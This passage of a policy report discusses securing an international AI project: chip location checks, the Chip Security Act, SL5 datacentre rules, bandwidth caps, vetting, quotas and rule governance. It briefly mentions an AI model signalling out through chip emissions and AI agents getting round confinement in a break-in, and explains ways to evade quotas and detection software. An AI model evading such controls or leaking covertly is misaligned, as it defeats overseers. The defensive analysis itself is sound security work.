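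Location checks could show whether a chip had moved. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because that time includes the journey in both directions. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but not closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

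This method relies on the chip's private key. If a smuggler extracts the key, a machine near the server can respond in place of a chip thousands of kilometres away. The check also needs an external connection, which the draft SL5 standard forbids for its most sensitive networks. The project could put trusted timing devices inside each building or rely on inspectors to count the chips.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

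Governments and chipmakers are developing location checks for the narrower purpose of stopping smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require protections against the diversion of advanced chips to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

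The bill has not become law. On 8 December 2026, congressional leaders released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be a location signal or an on-site audit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could hide the evidence before the auditors arrived. An international project would have to require random or short-notice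 audits in its own rules.

Companies have disagreed about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

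Nvidia itself has since begun to require some tracking. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their GPUs. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia will also inspect sites in person, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

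These measures make it more plausible that a project could track its own chips, but they would not satisfy its members. The Act's requirement covers chips that leave the United States, so other countries would learn nothing from it about the chips that stay there. Nvidia's software gives information to an American company, while the members would need records that all of them could check. Tracking a chip's location also does not show whether anyone has opened it, and a host state could tamper with a chip without moving it from its registered address.

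### What to do about chips that already exist

Even if every new AI chip had a guarantee processor, companies and governments would still own large numbers of older chips without one. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips, based on chipmakers' sales records and any existing government registers. They expect it to cover most of them fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in large datacentres and already keep records for export controls. The threshold for registration could be low, since registering a chip is a small burden and makes it easier to impose stricter checks later. Gaming chips could probably be exempt, as long as nobody was collecting them in large numbers.

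The hardest chips to find would be those a government wanted to hide, because it could order companies to falsify their records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, under which hidden stocks would matter a great deal. To find them, the paper suggests combining supply records and mandatory reports with intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, inspections at sites that another country finds suspicious, and information from whistleblowers. Aarne and Petrie accept that some chips would escape any census, but think the number could fall to a level comparable with other minor sources of computing power.

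A project that only wanted to secure its own work could avoid most of this search, although it would still have to worry about rivals outside the coalition. Its more immediate problem would be the older chips that its members wanted to contribute. Aarne and Petrie hope that owners could send some of them back to be retrofitted with guarantee processors and secure enclosures. A retrofit would protect a chip from then on, but it would not show what had happened to it before. Nobody from the other blocs would have watched its manufacture, and its previous owner might have had it for years.

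The members could assign these chips to tasks according to how much harm a compromised chip could do. Chips with a retrofitted interlock might handle protected weights, if inspectors were satisfied that the interlock controlled every connection. The rest could run experiments on small models or process public data, where a hidden Trojan could leak little of value.

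## What would a secure AI datacentre look like, and what would it make harder?

Sealed and inspected chips still need a building that keeps people away from them and limits what the chips can send out. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no facility or security plan today can allow full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against a leading state's top-priority operation. The evidence on what such a building needs therefore comes from draft standards and designs that have not been built.

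Existing security rules are not enough for an AI datacentre. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards with the needs of a datacentre that trains frontier models for a single owner. Ordinary security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving the building. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between chips, over links that have no inspection points and at speeds too high for the usual monitoring tools.

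The standards also neglect checkpoints, the portable copies of a half-trained model that developers save so they can resume training after a failure. The standards neglect the network that administrators use to restart and update servers remotely, too. An attacker who takes over this network can spread across the whole cluster.

The Foundation recommends adding AI-specific rules to an established standard, such as NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues built the draft SL5 standard this way. Its first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, because the task force wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

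### From the fence to the rack

The draft's physical rules come mainly from the American standards for rooms where intelligence staff handle secrets. Fences, guarded entrances and controlled areas surround the core of the site to give guards a chance to notice an intruder early. Every machine on the protected network is in this core, which the draft calls the Red Zone.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier that also muffles sound. The zone has no windows unless safety rules require them, and pipes and cables must not leave gaps in the barrier. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admits one authorised person at a time. Alarms cover the entrances and the space inside, and guards must respond within 5 minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away.

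A spy outside the walls could learn what chips are processing from the faint radio signals they give off or from changes in how much power they draw. The draft therefore requires radio shielding around the Red Zone and equipment that smooths the power supply. Racks that process protected weights need a second layer of shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. This layer also guards against an AI model sending messages by varying its chips' emissions.

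Shielding on this scale would be a large engineering job. A site with 100,000 GPUs in racks of 72 would need about 1,400 shielded racks, each with openings for power, data and cooling. The task force has not decided whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels of shielding.

The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones because an attacker could use them to spy on the site. This would cause trouble for an international project, since inspectors from other member states would want cameras there to show that nobody had opened a chip's casing. The members would have to agree on an exception, perhaps for jointly designed wired cameras that store their recordings inside the building.

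### The isolated network and its weight enclaves

The protected network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can still cover several sites, including offices in other cities, if each site has a Red Zone and encrypted links to the others.

Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. The second device encrypts the first one's output, so a flaw in one does not expose the data. If two rival blocs each supplied one of the devices, neither could read the traffic alone, but either could interrupt it, because a secure link has to stop when one of its devices fails. The draft leaves open how to provide backups for such links.

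The weight enclaves are inside this network and hold the machines that train, run, retrain or study protected models. The enclaves contain as little software as possible, and staff must test and sign every program before it enters. The draft forbids interactive coding there, so a researcher cannot type a quick command to look at the weights.

Most research therefore has to happen outside the enclaves. A powerful model inside an enclave might plan an experiment, and a less capable model elsewhere on the network would carry it out. AI-written code can run there without full human review, but only on confined machines with few privileges. AI agents got round similar restrictions in the Hugging Face break-in, so this confinement deserves as much testing as the outer defences.

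Data from outside also needs checking, because training material can contain hidden attacks. The data first goes to a physically separate staging area. Software scans it there and people review anything suspicious, but no scanner can yet detect such attacks reliably.

Two-person rules address risks that automated controls cannot. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present whenever anyone is in a Red Zone, and everyone else needs an escort. Sensitive operations on the weights need two people's approval, which the system can enforce by splitting a secret between them so that neither can act alone.

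### How a bandwidth cap slows theft

The enclave's last defence is a hardware limit on how much data can leave each second. It is meant to work even if every other measure has failed and nobody has noticed the theft.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. One byte is eight bits, so the whole model comes to 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it out is:

time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

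The theft takes about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, or about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second. A thief can shorten these times by storing each weight less precisely or by stealing a smaller model.

| What leaves the enclave | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, two bytes each | 16 trillion bits | 185 days | 4.4 hours |
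| A trillion weights, one byte each | 8 trillion bits | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| A trillion weights, half a byte each | 4 trillion bits | 46 days | 1.1 hours |
| A copy with 100 billion weights, one byte each | 800 billion bits | 9 days | 13 minutes |
| A copy with 10 billion weights, half a byte each | 40 billion bits | 11 hours | 40 seconds |

The bottom two rows assume that the thief has trained a smaller model to imitate the large one, a method called distillation. The smaller model would be less capable but might still be valuable or dangerous. To make it inside the enclave, the thief would have to run an unapproved training job, which the rule on signed code is meant to prevent.

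Thiergart and colleagues do not give a figure for the cap. They would set it based on the model's size and how long theft must remain impractical. For example, for the half-byte version in the table to take a year to steal, the cap would have to be 4 trillion bits divided by 31.5 million seconds, or about 127,000 bits per second. Uncompressed text takes roughly 32 bits per token, so the enclave could send out about 4,000 tokens per second, far fewer than a large datacentre can generate.

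The draft suggests several ways to work within a low cap. The enclave can delete a model's written reasoning and send only its conclusions, or combine the results of many experiments before releasing them. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can move into the enclave. The draft says the approach fails if the useful outputs are not much smaller than the model, in which case the site needs another defence.

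Even a low cap on outgoing data does little to prevent distillation outside the enclave. In a year, the cap of 127,000 bits per second would let out about 125 billion tokens of legitimate answers, and a rival who obtained them could train a model on them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, lists distillation through large numbers of automated queries among the main threats to AI datacentres. The project would have to protect the answers on the wider network and monitor who requests them.

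The cap is especially attractive to partners who distrust one another. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that a network cable can carry only so much data, even when somebody breaks the security rules. Inspectors could therefore test the cable's capacity without seeing any of the data on it. They would also have to make sure that there was no second cable and that nobody carried a drive out. Drives are a weakness because the draft allows staff to use encrypted ones for transfers that exceed the cap.

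### RAND's datacentre for finished models

A site used only for inference, which means running trained models, is the easiest kind to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built inference sites designed to reach SL5.

The design divides the system into strictly separate partitions and uses one-way links called data diodes to control the direction in which data can move. A simple diode has a light at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back. An attacker who takes over the receiving machine cannot use that link to reach the sender, but the sender never learns whether its message arrived.

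Partitions exchange data under protocols formally verified with the same kind of mathematical proof as seL4. RAND applies this strictness from the overall concept down to the circuits, and includes only the features the site needs, as Geelhood advises for nuclear inspection equipment.

RAND acknowledges that these datacentres would not suit most users. They would have limited outside connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that changes its models often, or serves millions of customers online, would struggle to work under these restrictions.

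According to RAND, operators could build these sites today with proven technology. In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but the new design has a narrower purpose than protecting everything an AI company does. RAND has yet to do the detailed design and prototyping, so no attacker has tried to break into a working version.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a smaller device called a "secure weight module", which would hold the weights and do all the computing inside a sealed, tamper-resistant boundary. Like RAND's building, it would gain much of its security by giving up flexibility. It would have no general-purpose software, and outsiders could do little more than submit a question and receive an answer.

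### Why training is harder to protect

A site that trains models needs most of the flexibility that RAND's design removes.

| | Running a finished model | Training a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed, so a digital fingerprint reveals any change | Change constantly, and staff save full copies as checkpoints |
| Software | Can stay the same for long periods | Researchers keep revising it |
| Incoming data | Users' questions and documents | Huge collections that may contain hidden attacks |
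| Chips working together | Sometimes a single rack | Many thousands |
| A hardware failure | Another rack can take over | Can halt the whole run |

Hardware failures are a security risk because someone has to repair the machines. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI datacentres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can stop a training run lasting several weeks. With one repair an hour, staff would enter the Red Zone 24 times a day, always with at least two people of the highest clearance. Each visit gives a dishonest technician an opportunity to breach security. Sealing spare chips into the system would mean fewer visits.

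Nevo would begin with small pilot sites that run models but do not pretrain them (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training). Engineers could use these sites to test security equipment and train staff. The sites could also serve as emergency shelters for a model whose importance became clear only after its developer had trained it. But if a spy had already copied the weights from the ordinary datacentre where it was trained, the shelter would protect only the project's own copy.

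An international project could therefore start with the kind of site RAND describes, but it could not meet Brundage's criterion there. That criterion covers weights *trained* at the project's datacentres, so it requires protection from the first day of training.

### Training across several countries

The draft standard requires each weight enclave to be inside a single building. A company can have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly, and staff must use encrypted drives to carry anything too large for the cap from one enclave to another. This is a serious obstacle for members who each want a datacentre on their own territory but also want to train one model together.

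Developers have good reasons to train across several sites, since one site may not have enough power or cooling for the largest models, and a fault there can stop the whole training run. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects its datacentres with its own fibre-optic cables so that they can work on the same model almost in real time. They warn that attackers can target such connections to intercept or alter the traffic.

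Capping the bandwidth between datacentres is difficult if they train a model together, because they have to exchange so much data. In the simplest method, each site processes different training examples and calculates a small adjustment to every weight. The sites then average their adjustments before they continue. For a trillion weights, at one byte per adjustment, each site has to send 8 trillion bits at every exchange. Exchanging once a minute requires a link of about 133 billion bits per second at each site, and a thief could send the whole model through that link in a minute. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, a single exchange would take 93 days.

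Thiergart and colleagues suggest one possible way round this, which they call speculative. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, the sites might exchange their adjustments once a day on physical drives, so a 100-day run would have only 100 exchanges. In the draft, they leave open whether that would work, and whether any number of encryption devices could protect a fast long-distance link from the strongest states, and they ask outside experts for help with both questions.

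Until someone answers these questions, the project could train each model at one site and send finished copies to other members on drives escorted by guards from several countries. Members could also divide the stages of training, with one site doing the pretraining and another the reinforcement learning. Either plan would fit the draft's rules, but the country with the main training site would have a lot of power over its partners.

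The scientists would not all have to move there, because the draft allows offices elsewhere to join the protected network if they have Red Zones. A researcher in Tokyo, for example, could propose experiments and read the results while the weights stayed in another country.

However, extra copies of a model create extra risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping a model's weights in a small number of places, because anyone monitoring its use has to monitor every running copy. It adds that another party must be able to verify the security of those places, and that reaching this standard could take many years. Members who want their own copy as insurance against being cut off would need the weights to be kept in more places.

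The draft also relies heavily on American institutions. Its building rules come from the US intelligence community, and its strongest option for encrypting links is equipment available only to the American government and its contractors. Members in other countries might be unable to buy it, and after Dual EC they might not want it. Members could keep the requirements but replace the American approvals with tests by several national laboratories.

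### Whose clearance would count?

The draft sorts staff into five levels, from ordinary employees at level 1 to the custodians of the weights at level 5. Everyone fills in a detailed background form modelled on the one for American security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview applicants and people who know them. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, and monitors senior staff more closely between checks.

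Some of these rules make little sense in a multinational workplace. From level 3 upwards, for example, employees must report foreign contacts, which in the project would include most of their colleagues. The rule would have to cover something narrower, such as undeclared meetings with officials or payments from a government.

The draft's larger problem is that companies lack the powers of a state. They cannot search intelligence files, and privacy laws limit what they may ask. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a California law can give job applicants the right to see a report about them, which makes it difficult to check confidentially for links to foreign spies. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two solutions under development: a partnership in which the government does the vetting, and the five-level system for companies without such a partnership.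 The partnership gives stronger assurance, but an international project would have to decide which government does the vetting.

If the host state vetted everyone, it could suddenly exclude the experts its partners trusted most. Just Security reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it would need a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation. A similar order to a project on American soil could shut out the staff of every other member.

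Alternatively, each member could vet its own citizens. This is workable between allies, but between rivals it would allow an intelligence service to clear its own spy. American law adds its own conditions. Its rules for military technology allow certain transfers of technical data to an employer's foreign staff if the government of the country where the employer is based has cleared them, or if the employer has checked them for close ties to certain countries. But the policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese nationals access to such data, which would cause problems if China joined.

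The project could combine the two approaches. A person's home country would investigate them, a panel from several members would decide, and how thoroughly they were checked would depend on what their job allowed them to do. Just Security recommends that AI companies match checks to access in this way. Most staff would need only basic checks, while the few who could move weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny.

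Some spies would still get through, so the two-person rule has to work even when they are present. If ten of 1,000 cleared staff secretly worked for one member state, and the project divided everyone into random pairs each day, the chance that a particular pair consisted of two spies would be (10 ÷ 1,000) × (9 ÷ 999), or about 0.009%. With 500 pairs a day, two spies would work together about once every 22 days. If each pair had to come from different blocs, those ten could never form a pair. The project should therefore choose partners by nationality as well as at random, although this would not help if two blocs' spies were cooperating.

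### Size, cost and shared buildings

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 sites to cost tens of billions of dollars, as much as the big commercial datacentres that Brundage contrasted with small, secure government ones. In Nevo's plan, the American government would own the SL5 sites and private partners would help to run them, much as they do at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. A feasibility study and pilot sites would come first. The study would also look for existing buildings to convert, which might save time, although the draft standard warns that this kind of construction can't be added at short notice.

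Companies could share some of the cost through the joint venture that Brundage suggested, in which they would use the same power supply and guards. If they kept their chips separate, they would avoid several dangers that Guo and Tomlinson associate with shared machines, such as one customer's data leaking to another or a malicious program escaping into another customer's part of the system.

A tenant could still deliberately change its power use or heat output to disrupt its neighbours, or try to learn about their work from the shared electricity and cooling. The draft SL5 standard does not yet specify how to isolate power, cooling and fire protection between Red Zones, or whether each enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A cautious project would start by giving each company its own rooms, cooling loops and power conditioner.

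Guo and Tomlinson describe a related "trust dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator wants to protect the building from both. In an international project, all three might come from different countries, and a fourth country might supply the guards. Separate chips make this easier at the start, because no company has to reveal its weights to the others. The partners would have to redesign the arrangement once they began to train models together.

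### Who would test the defences?

Several organisations are now writing rules for these buildings. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop, published by NIST (2026), lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Experience with real attacks is harder to find. According to a biography published by MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 datacentres with frontier AI companies. These could let people practise attacks before a full-sized site is built.

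Nevo wants the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA to lead the quarterly attack exercises on finished sites, and operators to fix serious weaknesses quickly. These agencies can use methods that commercial testers cannot. But an agency that finds a way in may prefer to keep it secret and use it later, and the project's other members would have no way of knowing.

An international project could invite attack teams from several blocs and give each the same access and time. Each team would submit its findings in a sealed file, and the project would then open all the files together. A team could still hide a weakness it found, but it would risk embarrassment if a rival reported the same one. Members might also refuse to use their best methods in front of one another, which would make the tests weaker than a real attack.

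A run of successful defences would also not rule out a serious weakness. If each attack had a 22% chance of success, a site attacked four times a year for three years would still withstand all twelve attacks about one time in twenty, because 0.78¹² is about 0.05. The members would learn more from detailed reports of how far each team got, especially if the teams started at different points: outside the fence, inside the Red Zone with a technician's pass, and on the network with a researcher's password.

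## Who would be allowed to use the computing power, and for what?

Guards, walls and bandwidth caps keep unauthorised people from using the project's machines, but they do not determine what authorised users may do. A scientist with valid access and a large allocation of chip time could do more damage than most intruders, so the members also need rules about who may use the machines and for what, and ways to enforce those rules.

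### Four kinds of access

"Access" to an AI project can mean four different things, and people who need one kind often don't need the others.

| Kind of access | What it allows | Who might hold it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running jobs on the chips | Training and testing models | Vetted laboratories and companies from member countries | Secret training of a dangerous model |
| Querying a model | Asking questions and reading the answers | Staff, members' governments and companies, perhaps the public | Help with an attack, or enough answers to train an imitation |
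| Handling the weights | Copying, moving or altering the model | A few custodians, always working in pairs | A theft that nobody can undo |
| Knowing the research secrets | Building a similar model elsewhere | Researchers, each in their own area | A leak in conversation |

Separating custodians' access from scientists' access limits what one person can do. A custodian can move an encrypted model without being able to read it or knowing how researchers trained it, and a scientist can query the model without having access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to approve any operation on protected weights, including at least one custodian with the highest clearance.

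Some tasks need more than one kind of access. For example, retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes both chip time and the model's weights. If different groups control the two, neither group can do it alone.

The distinction also matters for countries. A member might pay for a fifth of the chips and still have no right to a copy of the model trained on them. If a treaty promised only "access to the project's AI", members would be likely to dispute which kind of access that meant.

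### One request, from application to audit

Suppose a university laboratory in Japan wants to retrain one of the project's models on data about virus proteins, to help design vaccines. If the project combined the draft SL5 standard with the flexHEG proposals, the request would pass through seven steps.

Researchers first prove their identity with keys stored on physical devices, and the project confirms that they have passed its vetting. This stops an outsider with a stolen password, but not a vetted researcher who secretly works for an intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues also have not settled what the equivalent screening would be for people who aren't American citizens, who would make up much of an international project's staff.

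A committee then grants the laboratory a fixed number of chip hours from Japan's share. This limit prevents hoarding and reduces the harm one job can do, since nobody can train a frontier model on a few dozen chips. However, several laboratories could pool small allocations to run a job that no committee would have approved. To detect this, the project would have to check how jobs exchange data as well as checking each job separately.

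Next, biologists and security experts review the purpose. They would reject an explicit request to make a virus more infectious. The vaccine project is harder to judge, because a model that predicts how a virus might escape a vaccine could help both vaccine developers and attackers. Aarne and Petrie observe that malicious use often lies in what people do with a computation's results, so even a perfect inspection of the computation would miss it. The reviewers could therefore set conditions on the results. For example, the retrained model might have to stay on site, and the laboratory might receive only a list of vaccine candidates, after a second review.

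Once the reviewers approve the job, staff test and sign its code. The laboratory can't switch to a different program afterwards, because the chips will reject it. But the same program can produce a very different model from different data, so the reviewers should also take a digital fingerprint of the training data and check it when the job starts.

While a job runs, the guarantee processors check that it stays within its limits on chips and operations. They could also run software that scans for forbidden work. Petrie and Aarne warn that a determined cheat could keep altering a forbidden program until this software classified it as harmless. Keeping the software secret would make this harder, but members who have to trust it will want to read it. Alternatively, an AI model could examine the code and usage records on the site's own hardware, so that the laboratory can be confident its secrets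 aren't leaving the site.

The system keeps a log in which any later change can be detected, so the laboratory can't deny what it ran. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the log could stay on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, unless there is an incident, or go to regulators after a delay, when the research is less sensitive.

Finally, auditors compare the log with what the reviewers approved. They can also run improved detection software on old logs, so someone who fools the current software could still be caught later. But an audit may come after the harm is done. And if one of the Japanese researchers passed the results to a weapons programme, the log would not show it, and the project would depend on ordinary police and intelligence work.

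Putting every job through all seven steps would be far too slow for AI research, where a team may run many experiments a day. The project could approve a research plan and a set of signed tools once, then review individual jobs only if they use protected weights, exceed a certain size or concern a dangerous subject. The draft SL5 standard makes a similar distinction between the weight enclaves and the rest of the network.

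### How the chips could enforce a quota

A quota could limit a member's total use of the chips or the amount of computing that goes into a single model. Total use is fairly easy to measure, because each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip and the project adds up the counts from that member's jobs. Measuring the computing that goes into one model is harder, because thousands of chips contribute to it and exchange partial results.

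The counting scheme that Petrie and Aarne propose for this uses the interlock, the version of the guarantee processor that sits on the chip's only data path. It works as follows:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to erase its memory. The guarantee processor gives the chip a new session number and starts counting its operations from zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches a log that lists every chip that could have contributed to the data, with the number of operations each has done.
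3. The receiving guarantee processor merges this log with its own. It adds any chips that are missing from its list, and where a chip appears in both logs, it keeps the higher number.

The amount of computing used to produce a result is the sum of the numbers in its log. For example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends the result back.

| Event | Chip A's log | Chip B's log |
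|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

The correct total is 3,000. If the chips exchanged only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice.

Suppose the limit for this model is 4,000 operations. Chip A's count is 3,000, so it can do 1,000 more before its guarantee processor stops it. If chip C has done 1,500 operations on another part of the model and tries to send its result to A, A's guarantee processor will reject the data because the combined total would be 4,500. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar rule that would block any operation that took a training run over its limit, including one that merged earlier results.

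Even at full scale, with a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes, while the chips routinely exchange gigabytes. Real quotas would be much larger than 4,000. At full speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about six days.

The most obvious way to cheat is to stop at the limit, save the half-trained model and reload it as if it were new data from outside, which would restart the count at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences. Auditors could inspect incoming data and record its fingerprint, so that the chips accept only checked data, or the system could delay all outside data. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a cheat who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine delays between them, which would take at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and arrive at 30.) A delay of a few seconds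 might be enough to stop a cheat from secretly linking two clusters that run at the same time, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly.

Some work would still go uncounted. Suppose 100 chips each try to solve a problem, and only the one that succeeds sends its answer on as training material. That chip's log goes with the answer, but the other 99 chips send nothing, so their work is missing from the total. The gap could become large, since developers increasingly train models on the best of many attempts.

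The scheme also relies on each guarantee processor counting its chip's operations correctly. If the chip's maker had tampered with the built-in counters, they could show too few operations, so the processor would also need to check the code or the power consumption.

Even an accurate count of the compute used is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a historical rate at which the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, the same performance would need only an eighth of the compute after two years, so members would have to keep lowering a quota to hold capabilities steady. A quota would also do little to stop the harmful retraining of a finished model, because retraining needs few chips.

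### Proving what happened or blocking what is forbidden

A guarantee processor can use the count to sign a certificate that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or to stop the chip at 10²⁶. A certificate gives the other members evidence, but it is up to them to respond if someone breaks the rules or refuses to provide one. Stopping the chip prevents the violation, as long as nobody has defeated the hardware.

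Certificates give governments less new power than blocking does. Aarne and Petrie point out that users would always know what they were being asked to prove, and could refuse an illegal demand. But a member could abandon the agreement and immediately use all its chips for forbidden work. Blocking would prevent this, but its failure could be more one-sided. If one state found a flaw that freed its own chips, the others would still be bound by the rules, and that state could refuse to approve any change to the rules.

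Rules that the chips enforce by themselves also have to be precise enough to write as a program, and a rule like "do not train a dangerous model" is too vague for that. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that the chips block a few especially dangerous kinds of training, and that developers share verified test results for other powerful models. Chips could also enforce simple conditions on finished models, such as running a model above a certain size only if particular safeguards are switched on, which Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment.

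A shared project might not need this machinery for its own work. Aarne and Petrie argue that a single international project would not face the conflict between privacy and verification, and that flexHEGs would be more useful for controlling copies of its models elsewhere and for confirming that nobody was building a rival. Their argument is reasonable if the partners have already pooled their research. But in Brundage's first step, companies would share a building while keeping their chips and secrets separate, so they would have the same reasons as rival states to want verification that doesn't reveal their secrets.

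### Who writes the rules inside the chips?

Whoever can update a guarantee processor's rules controls what the chip will run. In Aarne and Petrie's basic proposal, every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would have to sign each update. The manufacturer would store the approvers' public keys in the guarantee processor when it assembled the device, so the chip could check the signatures itself.

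Each update would expire, so an owner who disliked a new rule could not keep the old one. If the approvers failed to agree on new rules, a majority of them could extend the current ones.

These details matter a lot when approvers disagree. Suppose there are five approvers, and the current limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run expires on 31 March. In January, tests show that some models below the limit could help terrorists make a biological weapon. Four approvers want to lower the limit to 10²⁵, and the fifth refuses.

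| How updates work | What happens on 31 March |
|---|---|
| All five must sign, and nobody can extend the old rules | Every chip stops |
| All five must sign, but any three can extend the old rules | The old limit stays if two of the four join the fifth, and otherwise every chip stops |
| Any four can change the rules | The lower limit takes effect |
| All five must sign, and expired chips fall back on a baseline | Large training runs stop, but small jobs continue |

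Under the basic scheme, the fifth approver would probably get its way, because the others could stop it only by letting their own chips shut down too. The approver most willing to take risks therefore sets the level of risk for the whole system, and adding approvers tends to raise that level. The threat of a shutdown is also more dangerous if one approver has secretly found a way round the rules, since only its chips would still work.

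Letting four of the five change the rules would break the deadlock, but the four could then use that power against the fifth, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that only the fifth used. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. Smaller states might share one approver's seat.

The baseline is a permanent set of minimum rights. It might allow any work on a small cluster with a slow network, and let owners keep running models that the approvers had once declared safe. Members would then have less to fear from an expired update or a hostile majority. But Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very hard to build into early flexHEGs. In another paper, Petrie and Aarne add that the approvers couldn't repair a security flaw in it unless the chips' owners cooperated.

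Petrie and Aarne describe the simpler option of requiring different levels of approval for different changes. Rewriting the whole system might take a large majority, while changing a number within an agreed range would take a smaller one. If the five approvers had agreed in advance that any three of them could move the limit between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the four could have lowered it in January without a crisis. This only works for choices the members foresee, but they could easily foresee needing to change the limit on the size of a training run.

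Extensions create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose all five approvers adopt a stricter rule, but three of them also secretly sign an extension of the old one and use it in a hidden datacentre. The chips there could not detect that newer rules exist. Members could require every chip to attest which version it is running, though a dishonest owner could claim that the hidden chips had been lost. A stronger remedy would be to keep each approver's signing key in a device that numbers every signature and cannot sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that device to future research.

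Another option is to have rules that could only be loosened over time, so that owners would not have to worry about an update imposing harsh new limits. The first version would have to be very strict, perhaps banning all large jobs except specific approved ones. This approach would be more suitable just after a serious AI accident than at a time when companies had to be persuaded to join.

### How Europe shares its supercomputers

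The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a public body, already shares computing power among many countries. It buys supercomputers with European governments and gives researchers and companies time on them. In April 2026, it was overseeing 19 "AI factories", which offer computing and support to small companies and startups, and 13 smaller branches (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

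Academic, public and industrial users in EU countries and some associated countries can apply to use EuroHPC supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The regular programme has separate tracks for science, industry and public administration. For industrial users of the AI factories, EXCELLERAT, an EU-funded centre that helps engineers use supercomputers, lists a small allocation for beginners, a fast track for up to 50,000 GPU hours and a large-scale track above that. Even on H100s running at full speed, 50,000 hours would provide about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, less than a fiftieth of what GPT-4's training took.

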